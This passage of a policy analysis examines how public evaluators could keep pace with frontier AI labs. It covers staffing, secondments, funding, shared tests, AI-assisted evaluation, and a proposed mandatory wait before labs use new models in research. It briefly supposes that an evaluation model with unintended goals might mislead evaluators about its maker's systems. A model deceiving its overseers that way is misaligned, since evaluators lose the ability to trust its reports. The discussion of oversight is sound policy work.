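Many of the people best able to assess frontier models work for the companies that build them. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. Khan notes that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with $15 million now, and expects the cost of scarce experts to limit the agency more than computing power does. Paying 50 specialists $500,000 each would cost $25 million, which is more than CAISI's current budget but a quarter of the proposed one. OpenAI suggested copying the flexible hiring rules of the government's semiconductor programme, but Khan points out that such rules speed up hiring without closing the pay gap.

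Secondments let an agency borrow people it couldn't afford to hire. Von Knebel describes schemes in three countries. The British civil service brings in private-sector staff for temporary posts, Singapore also sends its own officials to companies, and Canada aims to bring 50 leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields into government. Von Knebel reports no measurements of what officials learned from these schemes. Canada's 50 places are for the whole public service, so an AI regulator might get very few.

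More evidence exists on whether such moves corrupt regulators, but it is mixed. Some studies that von Knebel cites found that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average. Others found that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their final year in office. Both findings could be true if a reputation for toughness helps officials' careers until they have a particular job in mind.

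Von Knebel suggests a cooling-off period of at least two years before officials can join a company they oversaw. This would be a serious drawback for an AI researcher, whose knowledge of particular models would be out of date by then. An agency might therefore get better recruits with a shorter period and a strict rule against working on cases that involve a former or likely future employer.

Borrowed experts can also leave an agency more dependent on industry. If a visiting researcher does all the difficult work and then leaves, the agency needs another visitor for the next model. Von Knebel recommends making knowledge transfer an explicit aim of secondments. A visitor might, for instance, read transcripts alongside permanent staff and then watch them do the next assessment without help.

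Regulatory sandboxes have the same weakness. In a sandbox, companies test new products under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed, as the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has allowed since 2016. Officials get early, practical experience, but programmes often cost six figures or more, and what officials learn may not outlast the trial.

### Computing power, stable funding and shared tests

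Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so a public evaluator doesn't need a cluster as large as a lab's. Khan expects secure computers for classified work to be a bigger expense. Testers need these computers and staff with security clearances to check a model's answers against secret information about weapons.

Public computing power would also help universities and small evaluators. They could practise on open-weight models and repeat one another's experiments without a lab's permission. It would not give them access to closed models, so its main benefit would be to prepare them for when a lab granted that access or a law required it.

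Long-term funding lets an evaluator keep the same people through several generations of models, but who provides the money matters. Von Knebel notes that since drug companies began paying fees towards the FDA's reviews, approvals have become faster but withdrawals of drugs for safety reasons have increased. This association doesn't prove that the fees caused the withdrawals, but it is a reason for caution in New York and Illinois, which can charge the labs they oversee. Canada's energy regulator, by contrast, pays non-profit groups and individuals to prepare evidence for its hearings.

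OpenAI's framework would have CAISI certify private assessors and give them grants to grow. Khan questions whether the country needs a new private industry to assess about five frontier labs. Government staff might be able to start sooner, and they wouldn't depend on fees from the companies they assess. The argument for private assessors would be stronger if the number of models and internal deployments rose sharply.

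Shared test methods could shorten each assessment most directly. If evaluators in the example spend two of their three months designing tests and agreeing on definitions, reusing that work would cut the next assessment to one month, and they would finish before the next model appeared.

But agreeing on methods takes a long time. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) quotes the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as saying that an international standard on AI risk management took four to five years and that this was far too long. Khan cites a 2022 American law that requires companies to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, officials still had not settled which incidents count.

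There is also no agreed way to measure how far AI is improving itself. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop one with the labs' help, using measurements they supply. Khan warns that whoever defines this benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. Evaluators could avoid some of the delay by publishing provisional methods and revising them often. An American agency has less freedom to do this with binding rules because it has to consult the public and justify each change.

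### Using AI to understand AI

Evaluators could also use AI to read documents, search transcripts and analyse test results. The original theory of absorptive capacity assumed that people did all of an organisation's learning. Pedota tested that assumption through 40 interviews with technical and business staff at eight Italian firms that treat AI as a core asset. The firms each had fewer than 250 employees and worked in areas such as medical diagnosis, credit scoring and content generation.

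Pedota concludes that AI gives firms a second way to learn. People build on ideas they already have, while a machine-learning system finds statistical patterns in data and may connect fields that no employee knows well. One credit-risk firm feeds unfamiliar kinds of data into its algorithm to test whether they help predict anything. The more varied data a firm has already collected, the more its systems can get from new data. Pedota calls this existing data the firm's "data heritage" and treats it as part of what the firm knows.

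Like Catrinescu, Pedota thinks AI can also store some tacit knowledge, which colleagues can use after an expert leaves. For example, an evaluator's experienced staff could mark suspicious transcripts, and a model trained on their choices could search millions more.

People still have to guide this kind of learning. One technology chief warned that an algorithm may misread a major change in its environment once the company has begun to trust it. Pedota argues that firms need "cognitive duality", the ability to combine expertise in AI and in the subject at hand, usually by having specialists in each work closely together. A head of innovation said that in ten years they had never met a deep-learning expert who also understood a particular business problem well enough to produce a disruptive innovation. This suggests that a public agency that buys AI tools would still need staff who understand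 both the models and the harms the agency is worried about.

The interviews are better evidence of how these firms think AI helps than of how much it helps, because Pedota did not measure whether the firms learned more or made better decisions. The firms also sell AI systems, so they have a reason to speak well of AI. The results may not apply to large or public organisations.

AI could even widen the gap between labs and outsiders if Pedota is right that early users collect more data, learn more from it and become better at collecting the next batch. Pedota recommends shared data platforms to stop a few firms from keeping this advantage. The most useful data for AI evaluators are the labs' own transcripts and incident logs, so evaluators would need access to these before machine learning could help them much. They could start by pooling records from the tests they already run.

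AI tools also make mistakes that an evaluator could easily miss. Pedota lists invented facts and biases from unbalanced training data among the common problems, and they get worse when a model works in conditions unlike its training. An evaluator looking for new kinds of misbehaviour would often be using AI in such conditions. Its AI assistant might summarise a thousand incidents accurately but place the worst one deep in the report, because nothing in the assistant's training resembled it. Staff could reduce this risk by reading a random sample of the material before they see the model's conclusions.

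The best models for this work also come from the companies under review. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had free access to Anthropic's models when it assessed the company, and used them mostly to analyse data. Nothing suggests that this distorted the results. But a lab could withdraw such access, and a model with unintended goals might mislead evaluators about its maker's systems. An evaluator could repeat the most important analyses with a rival's model or an open-weight one and plant known problems in the data to see whether each model finds them.

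Even reliable AI might not help outsiders catch up, because labs can use it too. If AI cut an assessment from three months to six weeks, but also cut the time between models from two months to one, the report would still arrive after the next model. AI closes the gap only if it speeds up assessment more than it speeds up development.

### Proposals to slow development

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, a sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello.

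On July 28, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government. The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They argued that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone (reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not demand an immediate one.

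Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a dilemma in which all the labs might prefer a slower race, but a lab that slows down alone falls behind. After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said developers might have to pace AI to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. It therefore covers many policies short of a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a federal law with five parts:

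- Companies would assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
- Government testers or licensed private ones could block a release or a training run.
- Embedded evaluators would have access like that of employees.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- The government could block models whose safety and security had not improved along with their capabilities.

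The wait is the most direct attempt to slow the acceleration of AI research. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days, during which its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Amodei has said that this period could grow (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

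Anthropic also postponed the main training run for its next-generation models from November to at least January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Constantin adds that a day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

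Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better software for detecting misuse. This may make the public safer, but it could widen the gap between the lab and outsiders. If staff can use a new model for research after 14 days while customers wait for months, outsiders will have less time to study each model before the next arrives.

### How much a wait would slow a lab

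A 90-day wait would delay the next model by less than 90 days, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose a lab needs 60 days to build its next model with the newest one's help, and the newest model makes researchers 1.8 times as fast as the previous one does, the difference METR measured between Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 on a single task. During the wait, the researchers would do what would have taken 50 days with the newest model. They would then need another 10 days with the newest model, so the next model would take 100 days instead of 60, a delay of 40 days.

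| Wait | Time to build the next model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 0 |
| 14 days | 66 days | 6 days |
| 60 days | 87 days | 27 days |
| 90 days | 100 days | 40 days |

A three-month assessment that started on the first day would finish in time only with the longest of these waits. A wait has the largest effect when AI is contributing most to research, which is also when outsiders most need the time. If the new model made researchers only 1.2 times as fast, they could finish in 72 days with the old model alone, so no wait could delay them by more than 12 days.

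Companies could weaken the rule by improving a model in small steps, none of which counted as a significant advance. Regulators would also have to decide which work to prohibit. Fixing a bug in training software, for example, helps to build the next model even if nobody thinks of it as research. Lorica lists how to define AI-driven self-improvement as an open question for regulators.

### What outsiders could learn in 60 to 90 days

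METR spent 11 weeks assessing research speed at Anthropic and published the results 85 days after starting. A 60-day wait would have ended before METR finished, and a 90-day wait would have left officials five days to read the report and act on it. METR studied only one question at one lab, which had already collected much of the data.

A larger team could work somewhat faster. METR's two and a half full-time staff put in about 28 weeks of work between them. Ten people could in theory do the same work in under three weeks, but they would still have to wait for interviews, data and the lab's redactions. More time might not have settled the question. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it.

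Some questions need much less time. CIRG took two weeks to estimate the cost of Anthropic's lattice attack because its members knew the field and had precise results to check. Even in a 14-day wait, evaluators with tests ready could find out whether a model can carry out a known type of cyberattack. They would be less likely to discover a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for. Anthropic missed most of Mythos Preview's problems in its 24-hour review and found them through weeks of monitored staff use.

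A wait could provide similar evidence if evaluators watched staff use the new model for safety and security work. Two or three months would be long enough for many real projects. But the rule would forbid researchers from giving the model control of capability experiments, so evaluators would not see how it behaved in them. Evaluators could ask the lab to run a few such experiments in isolation and discard the results.

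### Arguments against slowing down

Slower development delays benefits as well as dangers, and Amodei gives the delayed benefits as one reason for rejecting a pause. A wait would restrict only the lab's use of a finished model for research, so the lab could still release the model to customers. If a 60-day wait had begun when Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, the first partners would have received the model 18 days before Anthropic could use it to improve its successor. But the wait would delay every later model, and people who could have used those models would wait longer for the benefits.

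Foreign competition limits how long the policy could last. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. In the example above, 60-to-90-day waits would delay six generations of models by a total of about five to eight months. If Chinese labs continued at full speed, the delay could use up much or all of the American lead. Amodei would try to preserve that lead with tighter export controls while seeking an agreement with China. The controls might slow Chinese labs, but they could also make an agreement harder to reach.

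Critics who fear losing control of AI think the delays are far too short. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. On this view, the driver should stop, but Anthropic is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability, in which case a 14-day wait for each generation would add at most 84 days.

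Other critics suspect that the labs want rules that will protect them from new competitors. O'Callahan (2026), who signed the July letter, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that the signatories O'Callahan knows are sincere. They may be, but sincere people can support rules that happen to benefit their employers. Von Knebel describes how the leading credit-rating agencies lobbied for an official designation that kept competitors out and helped create an oligopoly.

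The parts of Amodei's plan would affect competition differently. Khan says compulsory tests and audits could act as a tollbooth for start-ups trying to reach the frontier, depending on where the threshold lies and who pays. The wait required by the rule would set back the leading lab most, because its rivals could keep working until their own models were advanced enough to trigger it.

White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, found policymakers around the world divided over Amodei's first call, in September. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the November plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

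A 90-day wait required by Congress would achieve little if an agency spent the first two months hiring testers and negotiating access. OpenAI's framework would let a company release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be weakest when the agency was busiest. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. Congress could also start the waiting period only when evaluators have the model, the logs and a working test environment. That would give the lab a reason to hand these over quickly, but the agency would need its own firm deadline so that it could not delay the lab indefinitely by being unprepared.
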